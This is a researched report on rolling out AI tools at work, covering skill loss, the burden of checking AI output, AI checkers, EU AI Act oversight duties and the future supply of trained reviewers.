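This result is the opposite of never-skilling, but it is weak evidence. The study compares only three doctors with three others, so the difference is less precise than the 6,000 patients make it look. The doctors were not randomly assigned to their training, and one unusually careful doctor in the AI group could account for much of the gap. At most, the study shows that doctors can learn with AI and still be able to work without it. All six had also done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, while few novices in an office are supervised for their first 500 tasks.

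### Pilots and the skills that fade

Airline pilots learn to fly by hand before they rely on automation, so aviation has long been an example of giving the tool only to people who already know the job. The Polish researchers, in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, cite aviation as a field where too much automation has weakened manual skills.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. Automation is only one reason long-haul pilots get little practice, because their flights are also long. Still, the result is a reason not to treat years of service as proof of current skill.

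In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had sixteen airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' manual skills of reading the instruments and controlling the aircraft were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised them. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the cognitive tasks of keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

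Of these tasks, recognising a failed instrument is the most like catching an AI's mistake. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying also tended to do worse on the mental tasks. If the same holds for the support team, veterans might keep writing fluent replies but get worse at noticing when a customer's story doesn't make sense. But there were only sixteen pilots, and nobody had tested them before they began using automation, so some may always have been weak at these tasks.

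In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Its broader 2022 guidance on controlling the flight path also covered hand flying. Neither document requires pilots to fly by hand for a set number of hours. Aviation offers employers the principle of practising without automation, but no tested figure for how much work staff should do without AI.

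### A trial that could settle it

Together, the three colonoscopy studies make it unlikely that a few months of using AI does large, lasting damage to experienced doctors' skills. They don't rule out a smaller lasting loss, or a larger one that persists for as long as people use AI regularly. They also provide little evidence about people who hardly ever work without AI. In Poland, nearly half of the examinations after AI arrived were still unaided, and in Japan half of the rooms had no AI, so those doctors got far more unaided practice than the half day a week that the support manager might schedule.

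None of the three studies had a group of similar doctors who never received AI. A good trial would start with a comparison group, by randomly choosing some clinics to get the software and others to wait. The researchers would switch the AI off on randomly chosen days and compare doctors' performance on those days with performance on the same days at the waiting clinics. Anything that changed the mix of patients everywhere, such as the end of a screening programme, would then affect both groups. After a year or more, the researchers would remove the AI and measure how quickly any lost performance returned.

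Researchers would also need to record how long doctors spent looking, to distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of attention. They should add recordings in which the software marks harmless tissue or misses an adenoma, to measure how often doctors catch its errors.

A trial on this scale is possible, since Dominitz and colleagues had data from 42 American hospitals and clinics with AI and 97 without it, covering more than 330,000 colonoscopies. Detection at the sites without AI fell by only 0.7 percentage points over the same period. The Polish study lacked this kind of comparison. But the researchers measured what happened when AI was available, not how the same doctors performed without it, and they say the effect on skill remains undetermined.

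A trial would need about 820 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Detecting a fall half that size would take about 3,400 in each group. Randomising whole clinics would raise both figures, because results from the same doctor's patients are not independent.

The support manager could avoid the main weakness of the Polish study by testing the four veterans on the same kinds of request before and after the assistant arrives. This comparison would detect only large changes, though. With 30 planted errors per veteran in each test, a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 47% would be statistically significant only about half the time.

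## How much checking does each order create, and who does it?

A novice with an AI assistant gets through more work. If an experienced colleague has to check that work, the time spent checking offsets some of the gain, but the novice's output figures won't include that time. In the support team, the four veterans would do the checking.

At the software company, new workers resolved about 1.8 chats an hour without the assistant and 2.5 with it, a gain of 0.7. Suppose a veteran also resolves 2.5 chats an hour and has to read every chat that a novice handles with the assistant. At two minutes per chat, each hour of the novice's work takes five minutes of the veteran's time. The veteran could have resolved about 0.2 chats in that time, so the team still gains 0.5. At just under seven minutes per chat, the team gains nothing. Chats at that company lasted about 40 minutes, so a veteran might well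 need seven minutes to check whether the diagnosis was right.

The result is much better if veterans were already checking the novices' unaided work, because only the extra 0.7 chats then add to the veterans' load. In that case, the team gains as long as each check takes less than 24 minutes.

### Core developers after Copilot

Open-source software is a good place to look for this checking burden, because anyone can propose a change to a project and a small group of core developers decides whether to accept it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa et al., 2025) studied 2,755 such projects owned by Microsoft. In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot that supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The study compared projects in those languages with projects in others, such as Java and C++, over the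 year before the release and the year after.

Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more new lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests than the comparison projects. Each pull request also needed 2.4% more changes after submission. This extra rework tended to grow, reaching about 10% ten months after the release, but it was about 6% the following month. The developer who submitted the pull request usually makes these changes, but a reviewer then has to check it again.

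Xu and colleagues also followed 1,699 individual developers and sorted them by how many commits (saved code changes) each had made before the release. They called the most active quarter "core developers".

| Developers by earlier activity | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews of others' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | No clear change |
| Second quarter | +12% | +8% (borderline) | No clear change |
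| Third quarter | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Most active quarter (core) | −19% | No clear change | +6.5% (borderline) |

The rise in reviewing is less certain than the study's summary suggests. It falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.086), and the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 1% fall to a 14% rise. The evidence is firmer that core developers spread their reviewing over about 5% more projects than before.

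Extra reviewing also can't explain most of the 19% fall in core developers' own commits. The researchers estimate that each core developer did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits, and 10 reviews would have to take extraordinarily long to displace that much work.

Part of the fall is probably regression to the mean, because some developers were in the top quarter only after an unusually busy year. Comparing core developers in the supported languages with those in other languages would remove this effect, but the published model has no separate term for the second group. Regression to the mean doesn't explain why core developers reviewed more, since unusually high levels of reviewing should also fall afterward.

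The least active developers were not necessarily novices either, since some may have been senior engineers who worked mostly on other projects. The data also did not show who used Copilot. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that AI can move checking onto a project's most established people, but the 19% is not a reliable estimate of how much this affects them.

Xu and colleagues mention a more extreme case from January 2026. The volunteers behind cURL, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because useless AI-generated reports had overwhelmed them. Generating a report with AI takes almost no effort, but somebody has to read it to find out that it is worthless.

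Scientists describe a milder version of the same problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google. Respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time into more research. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI's output.

### The reported approval rule at Amazon

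In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon planned to give senior engineers more of this checking by requiring them to approve AI-assisted changes made by junior and mid-level engineers. The plan followed several outages of Amazon's shopping site, one of which stopped customers from checking out for about six hours. The newspaper cited an email by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology, according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

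Amazon replied that reports of new approval requirements were false. It said only one of the outages involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

Other documents support part of the newspaper's account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal papers that the broadcaster CNBC obtained, in which Treadwell wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. The Financial Times also saw two versions of a paper for the meeting about the outages. The first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting.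 Amazon's managers probably wanted more scrutiny of AI-assisted work, but there is no good evidence that the approval rule ever took effect.

Under a rule like this, senior engineers could still make AI-assisted changes without a second person looking at them, and experienced staff miss many of AI's errors too. Amazon did not say how experienced the engineer who trusted the wiki advice was. After an earlier incident in its cloud business, the company instead introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use, according to the technology news site The Stack. Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. If anyone with the same access does, the rule covers senior engineers too and spreads the reviewing over more people.

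An approval rule based on seniority also requires enough senior people. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and Roytburg says most of the first 14,000 were middle managers. It isn't clear how many of the people who left could have reviewed code.

### What a reviewer has to catch

Suppose an assistant drafts 1,000 replies and 50 of them are wrong. Suppose also that novices catch 20% of the errors and experienced staff catch 45%, roughly the rates for the least and most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

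| Who checks the drafts | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Novices alone | 10 | 40 |
| Experienced staff alone | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| Novices, then a reviewer who catches 45% of the remaining errors | 28 | 22 |
| Novices, then a reviewer who catches 25% of the remaining errors | 20 | 30 |
| Experienced staff, then a reviewer who catches 45% of the remaining errors | 34.9 | 15.1 |

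Novices with a good reviewer let fewer errors through than experienced staff working alone, because two people have looked at each reply. If r is the share of the errors missed by novices that the reviewer catches, the two arrangements let through equally many errors when 40 × (1 − r) = 27.5, which gives r = 31.25%. Below that, the company would let fewer errors through by having experienced staff use the assistant themselves.

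The errors that reach the reviewer are the ones a novice missed. Those are probably harder than average, so a reviewer who normally catches 45% of errors may have less room to spare than that rate suggests. Suppose the ten errors the novices caught were so obvious that experienced staff would have caught all ten. Experienced staff would have caught 22.5 errors in total, so they would notice only 12.5 of the 40 that remain. That is 31.25%, exactly the rate needed to break even. In this case the novices' checking adds nothing, and the reviewer breaks even only by checking somebody else's work as carefully as their own.

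Reviewers may well be less careful than that. In the small British experiment on mammograms, seeing the AI's output cut readers' detection rate for the cancers the AI had missed from 71% to 39%. If a reviewer who would catch 55% of errors unaided suffered the same proportional drop, the rate would fall to about 30%, just under the threshold. A reviewer also sees that a colleague has already accepted the AI's answer, which may make it look even safer.

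Haste makes this worse, as the pathologists' countdown and Alibaba's staff survey suggested. Reviewing is also monotonous. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer thinks human approval of AI's recommendations fails when people have to do it repeatedly, because people are inconsistent. This is one engineer's opinion, but it fits the experiments. Office workers may also have less uninterrupted time for careful reading. Roytburg cites the software company ActivTrak, which analyzed 164,000 workers and found that time for focused work fell by 9% after people adopted AI tools.

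Novices may check less carefully if they know a veteran will review everything. If their catch rate drops from 20% to 10%, 45 errors reach the reviewer instead of 40, and the reviewer then has to catch about 39% of them to match experienced staff working alone.

The support manager can't limit the assistant to experienced staff and still use it for all 1,000 weekly replies, because the four veterans handle only about a sixth of them. If only the veterans get the assistant, it drafts about 167 replies a week. About 8 of those are wrong, and 4 or 5 of the wrong ones reach customers. The novices' replies contain no AI errors, though novices make their own mistakes. If only the novices get the assistant, it drafts about 833 replies a week, of which about 42 are wrong. About 33 of the wrong replies reach customers without a veteran's review. If a veteran reads every reply and catches 45% of those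 remaining errors, about 18 reach customers. Reading the replies at two minutes each takes 28 hours a week, a fifth of the veterans' working time.

The veterans could read only the replies most likely to be wrong. Suppose a quarter of the novices' replies, mostly about payroll tax and unusual refunds, contain half of the errors the novices miss. Reading only those would take seven hours a week and leave about 26 wrong replies. The veterans would remove half as many errors as they would by reading every reply, in a quarter of the time. The manager would need to run an audit with planted errors to learn which requests belong in that quarter, and repeat it after each change to the assistant.

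### Letting AI check AI

If AI did the checking, human skill would matter less, and so would the order of rollout. This option is worth considering because the human reviewers in the example set a low standard for AI to match. An AI checker can read the thousandth reply as closely as the first, at any hour, without taking up experienced staff's time.

There is also evidence that people can make a good model's results worse. In Goh and colleagues' trial of difficult written cases, GPT-4 alone did much better than the doctors who could consult it. A wider review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, cited by Xu and colleagues, found that people and AI together do well at creating content but may do worse at judgement tasks than either alone. If that holds for a particular kind of request, adding a veteran to the process may introduce more errors than it removes.

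Those results don't show that AI can catch another AI's mistakes, though. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the model diagnosed cases from a summary that someone had already written. An AI reviewing a support reply has to judge whether another system misunderstood a customer who may have left out the most important fact.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) describes an experiment in which Hong and colleagues had AI models check each other. Five general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, interpreted the same head CT scan, and each then graded all five interpretations. One model graded on the assumption that the scan showed a recent stroke with swelling, and another on the assumption that it showed an old stroke with shrunken tissue. These diagnoses would call for very different treatment. Models also showed bias when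 grading their own answers, and some graded much more strictly than others.

Toma and Yusupov take this as a reason not to use such models for automated quality control. One scan is very little evidence for that, and companies have since released stronger models. The experiment is better evidence that employers should test an AI checker on cases with known answers, as they would test a person.

Two AI systems may also share a mistake. If an assistant gets a refund rule from an outdated page, a second model that uses the same page will probably approve the reply. At Amazon, a second AI tool with access only to the old wiki might have confirmed the advice the engineer followed. An AI checker is more useful if it has different information, such as the current policy database or the customer's payment record.

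An AI checker could also be used to select which replies people read. Suppose it flags 60% of the 50 wrong replies and 10% of the 950 correct ones, or 30 + 95 = 125 replies. At two minutes each, a veteran can read them in about four hours, compared with 33 hours for all 1,000. But the 20 wrong replies the checker misses go out unread. To match experienced staff who check everything and let 27.5 errors through, the veteran would have to correct 22.5 of the 30 flagged errors, or 75%. That may be realistic when a flag marks the exact sentence in doubt, but it still requires someone who knows the refund rule.

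Even the companies that build the most capable models rely heavily on people. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that agents write about half of the company's code, according to The Stack. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant overall acceleration of AI research and development, and that people remained involved in the parts AI was automating. At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's article on the findings, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026).

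That figure does not measure checking, because someone may steer an agent without reading its code closely, or review a change that the agent made alone. The share may also fall quickly. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. AI can speed up the work greatly while people still direct most of the changes.

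If AI takes over the routine checks first, the people who remain may need more skill. Toma and Yusupov argue that medical AI does best on common cases, so automating those would leave doctors with the unusual ones while their skills faded from lack of practice. Similarly, workers at Alibaba got back many of the chats that the AI agent could not handle. A novice would be poorly prepared to handle only such chats.

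### What EU law will require

Under the EU's AI Act, employers will not be able to assign oversight of some AI systems to whoever is available. The Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and divides those duties between the company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it.

Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice misled even the doctors who had trained in AI.

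Article 26 applies to the employer, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Neither article mentions years of service or sets a minimum catch rate. The requirements might exclude a veteran who has never learned how the system fails, or a well-trained novice whose colleagues expect them never to overrule it. A reviewer with 30 seconds for each decision arguably lacks the necessary support, but the Act sets no minimum review time.

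The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This avoids part of the problem in the worked example, where the reviewer already knows that a colleague has accepted the AI's answer.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them through amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.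 National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of the second group, so hospitals may have until August 2028 to meet these duties for software that marks suspected aneurysms. Some systems on the market before those dates will also have a grace period.

An assistant that suggests replies about refunds would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that scored the twenty novices to help decide whom to keep probably would, because the Act covers AI that evaluates workers. Even for high-risk uses, the law doesn't prevent an employer from giving AI to novices first, because someone else can oversee the system. But the employer would need enough competent overseers from the day the duties apply.

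## Will enough people be trained to check AI in future?

Most of the people who will check AI's work in ten years are novices today or have yet to start work, and either order of rollout could reduce their number. If experienced staff get AI first, they may use it to do the routine work that juniors used to do, which gives the employer less reason to hire juniors. If novices get it first, they may delegate most of their work to it, and fewer of them would then become competent.

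Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts use AI well because they spent their careers building judgement, and that their successors won't be ready when they are needed. Payroll records covering millions of people support part of this prediction, but other parts rest on models or guesswork.

### A shortage that builds slowly

A simple equation shows how the number of qualified reviewers changes. The figures used in it are illustrative and don't come from a real employer.

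reviewers next year = 95% of this year's reviewers + novices who qualify

Suppose a company has 100 reviewers and always has 50 novices. Each year 5% of the reviewers leave, and 10% of the novices become good enough to check AI's work alone. Five people leave and five qualify, so the company still has 100 reviewers. If only 5% of the novices qualify each year, the number of reviewers falls very slowly towards 50.

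| Novices and share who qualify | Qualify each year | Reviewers after 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 novices, 10% | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 novices, 5% | 2.5 | 89 | 80 | 50 |
| 25 novices, 10% | 2.5 | 89 | 80 | 50 |
| 25 novices, 5% | 1.25 | 83 | 70 | 25 |

Hiring half as many novices has the same effect as halving the share who qualify. With either change, the company loses two or three reviewers in the first year, which it could easily mistake for ordinary turnover. By the tenth year it has lost 20. If it then went back to qualifying five people a year, it would still have only 88 reviewers ten years later.

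The delay is shorter where experienced people leave sooner. Suppose a fifth of the support team's veterans leave each year. To keep four veterans on staff, the team needs an average of 0.8 novices to qualify each year, or 4% of its twenty novices. If only half as many qualify, the team will have about three veterans within three years.

The equation leaves out two ways to avoid the shortage. A company can hire reviewers from its rivals, though this doesn't help if the rivals have also stopped training them. AI may also improve until companies need fewer human reviewers. But if the amount of work to check grows by 5% a year for ten years while the number of reviewers falls to 80, each reviewer will have about twice as much to check.

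### When seniors do the juniors' work

In *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) describe how AI can remove the work that juniors learn from. In March 2026 they interviewed six experienced software engineers in South Korea and eight students or recent graduates preparing to enter the field. Most of the engineers said AI now let them do tasks they would once have passed to a junior, such as routine coding, documentation and first attempts at debugging.

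A start-up founder let many junior engineers go in the second half of 2025 and saw no effect on productivity. "What can a junior engineer do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription?" he asked. Yet he had begun his own career writing code as instructed and debugging it every day, and he told the interviewers that nobody had worked out where the next senior engineers would come from. His company may well have lost no output, but a few months are too short to reveal a shortage of experienced engineers.

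By contrast, juniors at a large electronics company still did much the same work and learned much the same things, with AI added, even though an engineer there could now do most of what juniors used to do. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes at large companies may protect junior work from decisions based only on efficiency. That is plausible, but they had only one clear example of each kind of company.

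The students' accounts concern the second way of losing reviewers. One student got the same grade in two similar courses, but felt that in the one where he relied on ChatGPT, he had mostly got better at using ChatGPT. He had tried to do assignments without AI until classmates who used it began to get nearly perfect scores. Another student said she had seen only good examples and didn't know what bad ones looked like. One of the experienced engineers described what juniors now lack in almost the same way.

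These interviews are good evidence of how the loss could happen, but they can't show how common it is. The researchers found the fourteen interviewees through their own networks. None was a junior employee, so all the study's information about junior work inside companies comes from senior people.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence on hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, with June 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson also worked on the customer support study.

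Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service, and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. The first version of the study, published in August 2025, instead emphasised a 13% decline, estimated with a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing that 13% with the new 19% would exaggerate how fast the gap has grown.

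The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, as we would expect if companies were giving junior work to senior staff who use AI. Young people were no more likely to leave exposed jobs than other jobs. The decline was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks.

The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. In their own summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they write that they can't yet answer that question definitively. There are several reasons for doubt:

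- **Education.** Exposed occupations employ more graduates. When the researchers adjusted for this, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed, shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points. The adjustment may remove the effect of some other problem facing graduates, or it may remove part of AI's own effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn in formal education.
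- **Earlier trends.** Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. In the payroll data, exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and then fell back. However, they had returned to their old relative position by late 2022 and kept falling for more than three years.
- **Remote work.** Lambert and Schindler found that the spread of working from home accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. The payroll researchers followed that method as closely as they could with their own data, and the link remained.
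- **The firms in the sample.** ADP's data overrepresent large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in a national survey, where it could have been chance. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services.

It is therefore well established that these firms employ fewer young people in exposed office jobs than they would have if the two groups had kept pace. It is much less certain how much of this is due to AI and how far it extends to the wider economy. Employment in exposed occupations as a whole fell by only 0.2% in the year to June 2026, according to Nela Richardson of ADP Research.

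*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) summarises the views of European and international institutions, which are more cautious. The European Central Bank attributes weak employment in the euro area mainly to an economic slowdown. It reports that youth employment in information and communication technology fell by 18.6% in three years, but finds that there isn't yet enough evidence to blame generative AI or remote work specifically. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, finds that language models' role in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited".

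These institutions disagree more about what caused the decline than about whether it happened. A company that hires fewer novices will have fewer reviewers later, even if it cut hiring because of a recession. But in that case, changing who gets AI first won't restore novice hiring.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the resulting shortage would develop slowly. With 19% fewer novices, the illustrative company would have about 40 instead of 50. If 10% still qualified each year, it would have 92 reviewers after ten years and 81 eventually. This loss is much smaller than if the share who qualify were halved.

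### Employers that plan to hire more juniors

Catrinescu reports that IBM announced it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, including for jobs that people say AI can do. IBM redesigned the jobs to involve less coding and more contact with customers, and it gave the future supply of senior staff as one of its reasons. This shows that a large employer can see the problem and decide to pay for more juniors, but not how many people IBM has hired. Juniors who mostly talk to customers may learn to judge whether a program meets a customer's needs without learning to find faults in its code.

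Other evidence on hiring is mixed. A spring survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers found that American employers planned to hire 5.6% more graduates from the class of 2026. In the autumn survey, they had planned to hire 2.4% fewer. But the job site Indeed had 7.5% fewer entry-level postings in May 2026 than a year before, and 14.7% more senior ones. People with more than ten years' experience made 30% of the applications for entry-level jobs, so some of those jobs may not go to novices.

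### How juniors pay for their training

An employer that trains a junior in general skills may lose them to a rival once the training ends. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms get around this by recovering the cost of training from the junior's work. For example, a law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts while learning the job. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has less to offer in return for training.

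Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, built a mathematical model of this bargain, in which juniors do simple work in exchange for training. AI takes over that simple work, but it can also make fully trained people more productive, which gives juniors more to learn and makes their later work more valuable.

The revised version of *Training in the Age of AI* compares the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI. If the trained person produces more than e times as much (e is a mathematical constant, about 2.72), training is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

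A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a junior works unpaid during training and can leave at any time. The senior must teach just fast enough to make staying worthwhile, so the junior's output must grow at r, the annual rate at which the junior discounts future earnings. If training lasts T years and ends at output X, output starts at X × e^(−rT). The senior's total gain, in today's money, is X × T × e^(−rT). This is largest when T = 1/r, so the junior's starting output is X/e, or about 37% of the final output.

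If AI alone produces less than that 37%, the senior can keep to the original plan. If it produces more, the senior has to teach the junior more at the start, which leaves less to teach later in exchange for work. Training then becomes shorter and less profitable, and further improvements in AI could make it collapse.

Suppose a fully trained support worker produces €60 of value an hour and a novice who can just outdo the AI produces €20. The ratio is 3, which is high enough to guarantee that training is worthwhile. If better AI raises these figures to €70 and €30, the ratio falls to 2.3, even though the trained worker has become more productive. Training might still be worthwhile, but it is no longer guaranteed to be.

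Rayo discusses some remedies in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). Juniors could agree to lower pay for an extended period after training, or governments could subsidise apprenticeships, but somebody would have to bear the cost. Rayo would rather universities taught more of the general principles that people need to direct AI and judge its output, so that graduates start above AI's level. Rayo's model describes incentives, and an employer would have to estimate its own ratio before drawing conclusions from it.

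### A manager with a three-year horizon

Hiring enough novices doesn't help if they never become competent. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) uses another model to explain why a manager who knows that AI erodes skill might still choose to use it heavily.

They divide AI's contribution into two parts. The skill-neutral part, α, is what AI adds regardless of who uses it, as when it fills in a standard reply. The skill-dependent part, β, is multiplied by the worker's skill, S, because a skilled person asks better questions and rejects bad answers. If the worker gives a share u of the work to AI, output is:

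output = (1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u

The first term is the work the person still does alone. In the second term, γ makes each further bit of delegation less useful, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

Skill changes according to another equation, in which S̄ is the most skill the worker could reach and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting:

yearly change in skill = κ × (S̄ × (1 − u) − S)

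If u stays constant, skill settles at S̄ × (1 − u). Someone who gives half the work to AI ends up with half of their potential skill.

AI's gains are immediate, but the loss of skill builds up over years. A manager who expects to move on in three years therefore gives that loss less weight than a worker planning a ten-year career does. With one set of illustrative values, the manager eventually has the worker hand 26% of the work to AI, while the worker would choose 14%. The equations give the paths below for the same values, with 100 as the level before AI.

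| Time since AI arrived | Manager's choice: skill | Manager's choice: output | Worker's choice: skill | Worker's choice: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 124 | 100 | 115 |
| 3 years | 84 | 105 | 91 | 105 |
| 5 years | 79 | 99 | 89 | 102 |
| Eventually | 74 | 94 | 86 | 99 |

When the manager leaves, output is still 5% higher than before AI. It falls below that earlier level only under the manager's successor. After three years, the two policies produce the same output, but the worker's skill is clearly lower under the manager's policy.

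In Caosun and Aral's model, even workers who choose how much to use AI end up producing slightly less than they did before they had it. They accept this because the early gains outweigh the small later loss. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases where workers are worse off over their whole working lives than they would have been without AI. Workers who choose their own level of use never fall into the trap, but a manager can put them in it by planning over a short enough period or by ignoring the value that workers place on their skill outside the job.

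In the model, when β is below 1, AI partly replaces skill, so the least skilled workers gain most from it and use it most. Under some conditions, this splits staff into two groups. In one example, workers who start with less than a third of their potential skill delegate more and more until they have no skill left, while those who start above that threshold use AI less and less and reach their full potential. If a real workplace worked this way, an employer should wait until novices had passed the threshold before giving them AI. The threshold is higher when the manager is more impatient, so some novices who would have become experts under a more patient manager never do.

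These results depend heavily on the skill equation, which assumes that using AI always displaces learning, but the trials of learning with AI had mixed results. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their model excludes tools that build skill. It also includes only one worker and no AI errors. The model still shows that warning managers about skill loss may not change their decisions. Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of a manager's bonus to how skilled their staff are several years later.

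### A firm with seniors and juniors

In a working paper revised in October 2026, Catrinescu extends this model from one worker to a firm with junior and senior staff. In the model, juniors do the codified half of the firm's tasks in 2022 and seniors do the tacit half. AI makes juniors much more productive, so the firm needs fewer of them at first. AI companies gradually codify work that only seniors could do before, and juniors with AI take it over at about a third of the cost.

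A junior can become a senior only by practising without AI on tasks that AI doesn't yet cover. In the main version of the model, juniors in 2035 get 36% as much of this practice as they did in 2022. Almost all of the loss comes from juniors delegating work to AI. If they delegated nothing, they would still get 98% as much practice as in 2022.

The firm also needs about a quarter fewer seniors than before, which postpones the shortage. It runs short of seniors in 2032, and the share of its work left undone as a result reaches 1.5% in 2035 and 9% in 2050. Catrinescu assumes that 5% of seniors retire each year, the same rate at which reviewers leave in the simple equation. In both cases, the problem builds for years before it affects output.

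Some of these results are close to being assumptions, and others change a great deal with figures that nobody has measured.

| Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Junior numbers reach their lowest point in 2027 | The speed at which firms adopt AI, which Catrinescu set in advance |
| Juniors later become a larger share of staff | AI companies continuing to codify senior work, at a guessed rate |
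| Practice falls to 36% of its old level by 2035 | Counting only unaided practice, and the power of the tools: other versions give 0% to 52% |
| 1.5% of work goes undone in 2035 | How much tacit work is specific to the firm: other guesses give 0% to 8% |

The model doesn't fit the payroll data very well either. Its main version produces an 8% gap between juniors and seniors by mid-2026, compared with the 19% gap in the data between young workers in more and less exposed occupations. It also implies that firms should already need far fewer seniors, but senior employment has been flat or rising. Catrinescu attributes this to employers keeping seniors they don't strictly need and to growing demand for seniors' work. Catrinescu also concedes that if AI companies codify senior work very slowly, the firm keeps its seniors and permanently employs fewer juniors, which would fit the 2026 data too.

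The extension is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. In one version, the firm gives juniors a fifth of the work that AI doesn't cover and has them do it unaided. This raises their practice from 36% to 59% of the 2022 level, and until 2050 the firm stays within 2% of the number of seniors it needs. But it loses about 4% of its output every year because juniors' work is weaker, and a manager judged on this year's figures has little reason to accept that loss.

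A junior who works through AI and has to deal with the consequences of its mistakes may learn where it tends to fail. Catrinescu leaves open whether this practice can replace unaided work. If it can, Catrinescu's model overestimates the loss. But where a senior signs off everything an agent does, the senior is blamed for missed errors and is probably the one who learns from them, rather than the junior.

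### How many novices qualify?

The payroll data measure how many young people have jobs in exposed occupations, and the trials of learning measure what people remember minutes or weeks after using AI. None of these studies measures the share of novices who become able to check AI's work each year, which is the other number in the simple equation. The worry about a future shortage of reviewers is therefore reasonable but still conjecture.

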